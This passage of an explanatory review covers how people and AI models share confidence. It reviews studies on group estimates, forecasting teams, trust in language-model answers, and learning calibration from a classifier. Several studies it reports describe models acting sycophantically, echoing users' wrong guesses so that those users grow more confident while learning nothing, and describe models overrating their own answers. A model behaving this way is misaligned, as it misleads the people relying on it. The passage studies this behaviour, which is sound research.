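where s₁ and s₂ are the partners' own sensitivities. The table compares this with two other theories, on a scale where the better partner alone has a sensitivity of 1.

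| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Pair flips a coin when it disagrees | Partners share confidence | Partners share what they saw and how reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

According to the confidence theory, two people do better together than the stronger partner would alone only if the weaker partner is at least about 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. Below that, working together makes the stronger partner's answers worse, because the weaker partner is sometimes very confident for poor reasons.

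The results matched this theory. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similarly able partners clearly outperformed their better member. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. On average, these pairs gained nothing over the better partner, and most of the very unequal pairs did worse. Pairs who could share their choices but not talk also gained nothing, even though they learned the right answer each time. Pairs who could talk gained even without being told the right answers.

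Discussion may matter less than learning how confident each person is. *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*, an article from the Psychonomic Society, notes that taking the more confident person's answer produces the same gain on this kind of task without any discussion. But Koriat's later experiments, described in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, found that pairs still follow the more confident person when that confidence is misleading, and then do worse than individuals. This could happen on misleading questions, such as whether New York is farther north than Rome.

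### Agreement without new knowledge

When people discuss numerical estimates, the group's accuracy depends on whose estimates they move towards. Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people's first estimates are 90, 110, 130 and 150. The table compares different targets, with everyone moving halfway towards the same one in each case. The typical individual error is the square root of the average squared error.

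| Everyone moves halfway towards | Estimates | Typical individual error | Group's average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (first estimates) | 90, 110, 130, 150 | 30 | 120 | 20 |
| The group's average | 105, 115, 125, 135 | 23 | 120 | 20 |
| The person who said 90 | 90, 100, 110, 120 | 12 | 105 | 5 |
| The person who said 150 | 120, 130, 140, 150 | 37 | 135 | 35 |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 60 to 30 in all three cases, so the group can't tell from its growing agreement whether it is getting closer to the truth.

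Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found something close to the second row. They asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Students sat in groups of 12 without talking and estimated each answer five times. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average after each round, everyone's estimates, or neither. They earned money for accurate answers and nothing for agreeing with others.

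Seeing other people's answers strongly narrowed the spread of estimates but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, as in the second row of the table, where the range no longer includes 100. Someone who asked these 12 people for advice would see them agree closely and could easily think they had formed their opinions independently. The students who saw others' answers also became more confident than those who did not.

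Some of that confidence may have been reasonable. The average squared error of any set of estimates equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. If the variance falls while the mean stays equally wrong, individuals must be getting closer to the truth on average. In the second row of the table, the typical person's error falls from 30 to 23. Lorenz and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 6 instead of as a probability, so we can't tell from their results whether confidence rose too much.

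### Who has the most influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the effect of social influence on group estimates depends on who can influence whom. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, in which no one had a special position, a centralised one, in which some people had much more influence than others, or a control group. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones.

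Social influence can improve even the average of a group's estimates if the people who know most change their minds least. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found this pattern when students discussed estimates in an online chat. The person with the best first estimate changed it less than the others did on 12 of 16 questions, and the person with the worst changed it more on all 16. In the example with four people, if those who said 90 and 110 keep their estimates and the others move halfway towards the average, the average falls from 120 to 115.

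*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a mathematical model that reproduced the results of an earlier experiment. It concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how accurate and how varied the group's starting estimates are, so influence is not good or bad in general. The results of any single experiment are therefore hard to generalise, since asking a few different questions could reverse them.

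In conversation, people's influence also depends on how confident they sound. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions in 211 teams, on questions about distances, historical dates and stock prices. People gave a private estimate and their confidence in it, talked for a few minutes, and then gave a new private estimate, without having to agree. Discussion was more likely to improve a team's average estimate when the members with better first estimates had also been more confident. The researchers attribute this to groups usually listening to their most confident members, who don't always know the most.

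Silver and colleagues call this match between confidence and knowledge collective calibration. It concerns only who is more confident than whom, unlike calibration in the usual sense, so a team in which everyone is far too sure can still have it if the best-informed person is the surest. It predicted improvement even among teams that were equally accurate to begin with. The researchers observed this match rather than creating it, so the study can't establish that it caused the improvement.

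In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Silver and Mellers said that teams became more confident after about 90% of discussions, but their average answer became more accurate after only 55 to 60%. This comparison may overstate how often teams gain confidence without gaining accuracy, because individual members can get closer to the truth while the team's average stays the same. People also expected beforehand that discussion would help and were sure afterwards that it had, so asking a team whether a discussion was useful reveals little about its effect on accuracy.

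### Debates in an auditorium

Discussion can do more than bring people's estimates closer together. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. They then answered all eight again alone.

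The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had an error 49% lower than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. The researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students, and the average of four group answers was again more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first answers.

A large crowd's average answer is less accurate than the average from a few small groups when the crowd's members tend to be wrong in the same direction. Averaging removes random errors but leaves shared ones. In an invented example, individuals' answers are 10 units too high on average, with random errors of about 30 units. Groups' answers are 5 units too high on average, with random errors of about 15.

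| Answers averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Five individuals | 16.7 |
| One group of five | 15.8 |
| 1,400 individuals | 10.0 |
| Four groups of five | 9.0 |

The data fit this explanation, since the groups' answers leaned less in one direction than the average of their members' first answers. However, a single group's answer was not significantly better than the average of five independent people's answers. A manager with only one team therefore has less reason to expect a benefit from discussion than someone who can average the results of several separate discussions.

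The groups seem to have improved by exchanging reasons. They did better than all seven simple rules that Navajas and colleagues tried for combining members' first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident person. In the laboratory, students rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done, at 7.7 out of 10. But they also rated following whoever sounded confident between 6 and 7, and people may not know how their group reached its answer. Having a second chance to think doesn't explain the gain, because averages of second answers to the undiscussed questions were less than 3% more accurate than averages of first answers.

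When people answered again alone, members of the same group gave more similar answers than before, while the groups' averages moved further apart. Averaging the answers of people from different groups therefore reduced errors by 26% more than averaging those of the same number of people who had talked to each other. All these results concern accuracy. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 10, but the study does not report whether discussion improved their calibration.

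### Teams in the forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project provides more direct evidence about probabilities. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on its first two years, when the project randomly assigned most people to forecast alone or in a team. Teams of up to 25 people, later 15, shared news and argued about their reasons on a website. In the first year, another group worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed.

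The next table gives average Brier scores for people without training in probability, on the scale where a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
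| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped a little, and working in a team helped much more. The website did not systematically show team members each other's forecasts, so they probably gained more from information and argument than from copying. Members who wrote more comments were also somewhat more accurate. But the teams received extra training in how to weigh evidence and criticise each other constructively, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

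Teams had better resolution in both years, but Mellers and colleagues report better calibration from teamwork only for the second. The second-year result still shows that discussion need not make people more overconfident. These teams had months to work, precise questions and regular scores, while the laboratory groups had a few minutes and usually no feedback.

According to a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, a 2021 analysis by Satopää and colleagues attributed the largest part of the teams' improvement to less random variation in their forecasts, and smaller parts to better information and less bias. Teammates may have shared facts and also caught each other's careless or erratic forecasts.

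In the second year, the project also put its 60 best forecasters into five elite teams. They were far more accurate than everyone else, and better calibrated than trained people in ordinary teams. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams. The project chose these people for their past results and had no similar group working alone, so it is unclear how much their teammates improved their forecasts.

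### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

People can get the benefits of discussion with less herding if they each write down a private estimate, discuss their reasons, and then write down a second private estimate. The first estimate records what each person thought before hearing anyone else, and the second lets them learn from the discussion without having to agree with the group in public.

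Gürçay and colleagues tested this procedure against a control group whose members made both estimates without talking. Each of their three groups had more than 90 students. Students who discussed the questions had 90 seconds in an online chat of 8 to 10 people, where they could see everyone's first estimate and confidence. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of 16 questions, while the control group's did not improve on any. Paying people for the group's accuracy instead of their own made no consistent difference.

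Gürçay and colleagues also reanalysed Lorenz and colleagues' data, using the plain distance from the truth and different statistical tests, and found that influence had helped there too. The original disagreement was therefore partly about measurement. Lorenz and colleagues had mainly asked whether the group's average improved, while Gürçay and colleagues compared individuals' errors, which can fall even if the average gets no better.

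The students' confidence did not rise consistently after discussion. This is weak evidence that discussion leaves people's confidence in their own answers unchanged, so it may not contradict the other studies. Those in the chat groups rated their confidence by saying how many other members would do worse than them. If everyone in a group improves together, nobody has reason to expect to beat more of the others.

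The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, is a more formal version of the same idea. A moderator collects private estimates and reasons, circulates them anonymously and asks for revised estimates, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review in which Delphi groups were more accurate than both independent individuals and ordinary discussion groups in most comparisons, and a 1974 experiment in which Delphi groups did better when they received reasons as well as numbers. However, participants can still give their own view too much weight, and expressions of confidence can hint at who wrote them.

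Making second estimates in private doesn't remove the influence of a confident but mistaken colleague. The teams studied by Silver and colleagues did this, and their averages still often failed to improve. Mellers and Silver suggested three further rules in their interview. Members should think of at least one reason they might be wrong, hear everyone's estimate and reasons, and change their own estimate only if they trust those reasons. The researchers were still testing these rules at the time.

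## Conversation with a language model

A person can discuss a question with a language model instead of a colleague. The model gives a forecast, the person objects or adds a fact, and the model replies with a revised forecast. In theory, if both stay calibrated, they should agree on a forecast more accurate than either had at first. In experiments, both people and models often fail to stay calibrated.

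### What theory promises

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people can't agree to disagree. He assumed that they start with the same beliefs and update them by the rules of probability. He also assumed that each knows the other's current forecast, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Their forecasts must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it, because a rational partner's forecast is itself evidence. Someone who forecasts 40% and hears such a partner say 70% learns that the partner has seen evidence that the event is more likely. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two such people can get close to agreement in a limited number of messages, however complicated their evidence.

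Doctors and forecasters are not perfectly rational. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces rationality with conversation calibration, which is easier to meet and can be checked against past data. Suppose a doctor and a model exchange forecasts of whether each of many patients has a disease. Among all the cases in which the model has just given 60% and the doctor replies with 40%, about 40% of the patients should have the disease. The doctor meets the condition if her replies match the actual rate in this way for every pair of forecasts at every stage of the conversation. The model must meet the same condition when it replies to the doctor.

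A doctor can be calibrated in the ordinary sense and still ignore information in the model's forecast. Suppose that 40% of all the patients to whom the doctor gives a 40% chance of disease have it. If the share is 55% among those to whom the model had given 60%, and 25% among those to whom it had given 10%, the doctor has ignored something in the model's forecast. A perfectly rational doctor's forecast would also have to be right given the whole conversation, not just its two latest numbers.

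Let e be the gap between forecasts that the two parties are willing to accept, and d a small share of days. Collina and colleagues prove that if both parties meet the condition over a long enough period, then on all but a share d of days they come within e of each other in at most

1/(e²d) rounds

and their final forecasts have a lower squared error than either party's first ones.

The proof uses the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. A reply that is calibrated given the previous forecast lowers this error by the average squared gap between the two forecasts. In the example, replacing 60% with a calibrated 40% lowers it from 0.28 to 0.24, a drop of 0.2². Each round in which the parties are more than e apart on more than a share d of days therefore lowers the error by at least e²d. Since the error is always between 0 and 1, there can be at most 1/(e²d) such rounds.

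If e and d are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. For yes-or-no questions, the same argument gives a limit of 250 rounds, because a calibrated first forecast has an average Brier score of at most 0.25. These are worst cases, and many conversations could end after two or three messages, but the theorem guarantees little about a chat of ordinary length.

Agreement also doesn't mean that the parties have pooled everything they know. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, each party sees a different toss, and the question is whether the tosses match. Both say 50% and agree at once, although together they know the answer.

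Collina and colleagues also show how to convert any predictive model into one that meets its part of the condition, whoever its partner is, but they assume that the human meets the other part.

### How a third message can change a decision

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why it matters that the parties exchange probabilities and not just verdicts. Two agents start at 50% and must decide between yes and no. Agent A knows the first and third of three clues, and agent B knows the second. Each clue can count for or against yes, depending on the clues before it, so A can't interpret the third clue without knowing B's.

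In one case, A's first clue raises the probability to 0.70, and A sends that number. B infers the first clue from it and combines it with B's own clue, which lowers the probability by 0.15, so B replies with 0.55. A works out B's clue from that reply and can now interpret the third clue, which lowers the probability by another 0.10. The final forecast is 0.45, and the decision changes from yes to no.

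| Message | Sender | Probability | Answer if they exchange only yes or no | Average Brier score of the probabilities over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.70 | Yes | 0.210 |
| 2 | B | 0.55 | Yes | 0.188 |
| 3 | A | 0.45 | Yes | 0.178 |

If the agents could have exchanged only "yes" or "no", they would have stayed at yes. B would answer yes at 0.55, but also at 0.85, the result of the opposite clue. A therefore learns nothing from B's answer and never finds out how to interpret the third clue. Over all combinations of clues, agents who exchange only yes-or-no answers make the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

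The study tested AI agents rather than people. In its main experiment, two copies of a language model each saw half of a maze and had to agree on a route. For three of the four models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves, and for the fourth it worked only slightly better. Probabilities are useful to a partner only if they are calibrated, and the models' stated probabilities often were not. When the researchers used past results to correct the probabilities before passing them on, success rates at least doubled after four rounds. For one of the models, much of this gain came from learning that the right move was nearly always down or right.

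Language models also overrate their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. A model with this bias would probably revise its forecast too little when a user disagreed.

### Following a model's wrong answers

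In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 participants four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked the model each question beforehand and chosen the questions so that its answer was right on three of each participant's four.

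The conversations raised the probability that people gave to the correct answer from 52% to 75%. But the probability they gave to the model's guess rose more, from 53% to 81%, so they were moving towards the model even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Someone who started at 50% and shifted by the average amount would end at 82% for the model's guess when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

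Each participant had one question on which the model's guess was wrong. In 72 of these 192 cases, the person ended up favouring the right answer, and in the other 62% or so they did not. Some of these errors were unavoidable. A person who knows nothing about Lojban should give 75% to a source that is right three quarters of the time, and will be misled when it is wrong. A clearer sign of a problem is that people were right on 71% of all the questions after the conversation, while the model's guesses were right on 75%. Departing from the model's guesses therefore lost people slightly more correct answers than it gained them.

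Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both answers. This was meant to make them consider the alternative, and it did reduce the influence of the model's guess. They were more accurate when the guess was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve, and their Brier score was worse (0.376 versus 0.329). The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical in general without making them much better at telling when to be sceptical.

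Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong guess. In 20 of them, the model, GPT-3.5, had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, people had noticed the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but it would probably also contradict itself less, so people would less often get one of the main warnings they relied on.

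Checking a model's answer elsewhere doesn't necessarily stop people from trusting it when it's wrong. In a second study, people who searched the internet to verify long answers from GPT-4 became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### What readers think a model knows

One reason people follow wrong answers is that the text doesn't show how unsure the model is. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers before it writes one, and these probabilities help predict whether its answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

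People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. When one answer was right and another wrong, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions, which the researchers chose to cover the whole range of model confidence. As a result, the models got only 50 to 63% right. Readers who expected the accuracy that these models usually achieve would have looked overconfident, like the quiz-takers whom Gigerenzer and colleagues defended. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

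In a further experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. Even the long explanations were fairly short, with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, compared with 34 for the short ones. People also gave lower probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure".

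A simple remedy is to match the wording of a model's answer to its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the judgements in which the wording already matched. People's estimates were then closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing answers, so nobody in the study used an assistant that worked this way. The remedy also requires the model's internal confidence to be reasonably accurate, since readers would otherwise learn to trust misleading wording.

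### Too little trust and too much

Kong, Lyu and colleagues analysed conversations with language models in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026). Their data came from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning and stated their confidence in each answer. The workers then consulted either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but they gave the model's evidence only 0.285 of the weight that an ideal user would.

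This figure applies to odds, like the 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists. Suppose a person thinks answer A is 70% likely, and the model has separate evidence that makes answer B 90% likely. An ideal user would combine the two and give B about 79%. With a weight of 0.285, the model's odds of 9 to 1 shrink to less than 2 to 1, and the person keeps A. A person who started at 50% would still choose B, so under-trust changes the answer mainly when people already favour a different one.

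The workers who used GPT-4o adopted its answer in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule chose the answer more likely to be right, based only on the worker's confidence and how often the model got that question right. It adopted GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. For Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the model's reply and judge its reasoning.

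The workers were probably more reasonable than the weight of 0.285 suggests. Kong and colleagues measured the model's evidence by asking it the same question up to 50 times and counting the right answers. The workers saw only one reply, so they couldn't know whether the model was right on that question 60% or 98% of the time. Without that information, they should have responded less to differences in the model's accuracy between questions, however much they trusted the model in general.

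These results fit together once the tasks and measures are set side by side.

| Study | Accuracy of the model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | Final answers when the model's guess was wrong | 62% failed to reach the right answer |
| Steyvers and colleagues | 50 to 63% | People's estimates of the model's accuracy | Usually too high |
| Kong and colleagues, GPT-4o only | 88% | How often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed | 70%, when 92% would have been better |

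The same behaviour can count as both errors. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 questions, and the model is right on 80 of them and the person on 20. The person can't tell when the model is right, and switches to its answer 70% of the time. They will wrongly reject the model's answer on 24 questions and wrongly follow it on 14. That leaves them with 62 right answers, when always switching would have given them 80. A researcher who looks only at the model's mistakes will report that people follow 70% of them, while one who looks at overall accuracy will report that people trust the model too little.

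People's errors also vary with how much they trust the model, which an average over all users would hide. In *Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 study of people working with a language-model assistant, those who rated their trust below 5 rejected its advice 65% of the time when they should have followed it. Those who rated their trust above 8 wrongly accepted its advice 56% of the time. When the assistant gave supporting reasons to people with low trust and opposing reasons to people with high trust, these rates fell to 44% and 42%.

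### Confidence before and after a conversation

A person who states a view before hearing the model also influences what the model says next. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how this affects confidence. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their current guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence that fitted the true rule.

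| How the model chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Instructed to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Taken from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Without special instructions, the model affected people almost the same way as one told to confirm whatever they believed. People became more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. Those who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Their confidence also fell sharply, and most of that drop was justified because seven in ten still had the wrong rule at the end.

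Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to a perfectly logical person who misunderstands where the examples come from. Suppose someone is 50% sure that the rule is "rising by two", and that only one in ten random examples would rise by two if the rule were something broader. A random example that rises by two is then ten times as likely under the person's rule, so it should raise their confidence to 91%. But if the model picked the example to match the guess, it would have appeared under either rule, and confidence should stay at 50%. A user who treats a matching example as a random one becomes surer each time without learning anything. This breaks conversation calibration, because the person's forecast after the model's reply no longer matches the frequencies.

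The task exaggerates the danger because the researchers chose a puzzle whose obvious answer is wrong. If someone's first idea were right, the same agreeable model would make them more confident in a correct answer. The experiment still shows that a model's agreement is weak evidence when the user has already revealed their own view.

Instructions can make a model less agreeable, but users may not like the result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with GPT-5.4-mini. Participants were more likely to lose confidence in their views when the model was instructed to put accuracy before agreement than when they used the default model. They also rated the instructed model less satisfying and less trustworthy. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the instructed model was right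 82% of the time and the default model 60%. Opinions on a four-day week have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether losing confidence improved participants' calibration. It does suggest that companies that train models on users' ratings may reward the agreeable behaviour that Batista and Griffiths found harmful.

Access to a language model can make people both more confident and better calibrated. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices answering biology questions with and without language models. Those with the models were more confident throughout, but they were also better calibrated, because their answers improved by more than their confidence rose. Both groups were still far too confident. When they reported 100% confidence, people with the models scored about 0.45 on average, and the others about 0.35.

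### Overrating work done with a model

People who use a model also have to judge how good the joint result is. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each one. Participants then estimated how many they had got right.

| Questions right out of 20 | People's estimate | Actual |
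|---|---|---|
| The person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| The person without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 (a different group, in an earlier study) |

People correctly thought that ChatGPT had helped them, but they overestimated their score with its help by about 3.5 questions and ChatGPT's own score by about four. This suggests that they overrated their joint work largely because they overrated the model. About 59% described relying on it heavily, mostly by pasting in the question and accepting the answer, so in estimating their own score they were in effect estimating ChatGPT's.

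Their confidence in single answers was also too high. It averaged 82% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, but only 65% of the answers were correct. People who knew more about the technology behind AI were more confident and estimated their scores less accurately.

The first study did not include a group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show that the conversation caused the overconfidence. People overestimate themselves on this test without AI too, although Fernandes and colleagues calculate that the bias was about twice as large with it. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second study that did include such a group. The researchers split 452 people into a group with AI and a group without, and offered a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. Even with a bonus at stake, the people with AI again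 scored higher and again overestimated their scores, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the overestimates.

The effect doesn't appear in every setting. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their scores on a final test of six questions. Those who had worked with an AI assistant underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions on average, and those who had worked without one by 0.93, but the differences among all the groups could easily be due to chance. Difficulty may explain part of the contrast with the law school questions, since people tend to overrate themselves on hard tests and underrate themselves on easy ones. The law school questions were also hard for ChatGPT, which got about a third of them wrong while explaining each answer fluently.

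### Separating the talk from the answer

In most of these experiments, people received the model's answer and the accompanying text together, so any improvement may be due to the answer alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people the answer and the explanation separately. They gave 27 people puzzles that involved finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. People answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either text or a picture highlighting the parts that had influenced the AI.

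| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made people more accurate without making them more confident, while the explanation made them slightly more confident but no more accurate. The study was small, but the pattern matches what Steyvers and colleagues found for longer explanations.

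In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not improve their accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

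Explanations can help when readers can check them. Cohen and colleagues tested 80 people on law school logic questions chosen so that the AI was right on 60% of them.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

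Here the explanation made people better both at following the AI when it was right and at correcting it when it was wrong, which more trust alone could not do. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is large. The explanation probably helped because the question itself contains everything needed to test a logical argument, so a reader can see that a step doesn't follow even if they couldn't solve the problem alone. An explanation of why a student will probably fail can't be checked this way, because the reason can be sensible and the prediction still wrong.

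Forecasts of future events are closer to the second kind of problem. A person can check whether the facts in a model's explanation are true, but not whether those facts justify a forecast of 70% instead of 50%. We might therefore expect conversation about a forecast to help mostly when it brings up facts that the person or the model lacked, and otherwise to make people more confident without making them more accurate.

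None of these experiments directly tests how discussing a forecast with a model, rather than only seeing it, affects people's own forecasts. Experiments in which people only read an explanation don't show the effect of arguing with a model. Recchia and colleagues let people argue with the model but had no group that saw only its answer. In the forecasting experiment of Schoenegger and colleagues, every group had a chatbot. A direct test would show some people only a model's probability, let others discuss it with the same model, and record everyone's forecasts before and after.

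## Learning calibration from a model's displayed probabilities

Most experiments on advice measure people's answers while the model is available. But someone who sees a model's probabilities every day may also start to give different probabilities when working alone. The most direct test of whether this improves calibration is *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the November 2026 experiment in which 300 novices judged white blood cells. At first, the novices' estimates were so extreme that answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better.

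### One model shown in three ways

The participants first studied 40 labelled images. They then gave the probability that each of 100 cells was cancerous (strictly, a blast, an immature cell that in large numbers is a sign of cancer), and saw the right answer after each judgement. For the next 100 cells, they saw a classifier's prediction after each judgement instead. In the final test, they saw neither predictions nor answers. The main comparison is between their judgements of the first 100 cells and of 120 new cells in the test.

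The classifier was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. The researchers split them into three groups of 100. The first saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it to reproduce the average probabilities of skilled human annotators. The second saw the same probabilities stretched towards 0% and 100% to match the model's accuracy. More than 80% of the stretched probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only a category, such as "Blast". All three displays implied the same category for any given cell, so they differed only in how much certainty they showed.

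| What people saw in practice | Calibration error, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063, 0.041 | 70.3%, 73.9% | 0.29, 0.55 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062, 0.068 | 69.2%, 72.2% | 0.28, 0.28 |
| Categories only | 0.067, 0.067 | 67.3%, 69.9% | 0.29, 0.33 |

Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error (reliability) fell by about a third, close to the displayed probabilities' own error of 0.036. Their calibration error and resolution imply that their Brier score improved from about 0.255 to 0.223, while the other groups still scored worse than 0.25. The bonus probably doesn't explain the change. A person's chance of winning $4 was one minus their Brier score in the test, so the improvement was worth about 13 cents.

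Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in every group, with no clear difference between them. No group practised without a model, so it is unclear how much of that rise came from the predictions and how much from practice.

The slope in the last column measures over-extremity. It comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to people's answers:

log(actual odds) = slope × log(stated odds) + bias

A calibrated person has a slope of 1 and a bias of 0, and a slope below 1 means that the person's probabilities are too extreme. If we ignore the bias, which was small, a slope of 0.29 means that when people gave a cell a 90% chance of being cancerous, it was cancerous about 65% of the time. At a slope of 0.55, it was cancerous 77% of the time. The probabilities given by novices who had seen the cautious display were still too extreme, but much less so.

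### Which cells are hard

People can become better calibrated by being more cautious about every case, or by learning which cases deserve caution. Suppose a novice thinks that 40 cells are cancerous, and 28 of them are. If the novice gives each cell a 70% probability of being cancerous, the probabilities are calibrated and their Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A novice who could tell clear cells from doubtful ones might instead give 85% to 20 cells, of which 17 are cancerous, and 55% to the other 20, of which 11 are. These probabilities are also calibrated, but their score is 0.19. The second novice classifies cells no more accurately, but knows when to ask for help.

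To find out which had happened, the researchers replaced each person's stated probabilities with the frequencies that the fitted curve assigned to them. This would undo the change if a person had only pulled every answer towards 50%, so the corrected answers would look the same before and after practice. If the person had instead learned which cells were hard, the corrected answers would be more spread out after practice.

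The corrected answers spread out very slightly in all three groups, with no obvious difference between them, even though the people who saw only categories had no information about which cells the model found difficult. The researchers had not planned this analysis and judged the result from a graph, so they could have missed a small effect. Any improvement in the cautious group's resolution was also small enough to be due to chance. Most likely, these people had become more cautious overall. Their stated confidence of 90% was closer to how often they were right, but they had little new information to add to a model's forecast.

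### Why the better-calibrated display did not help

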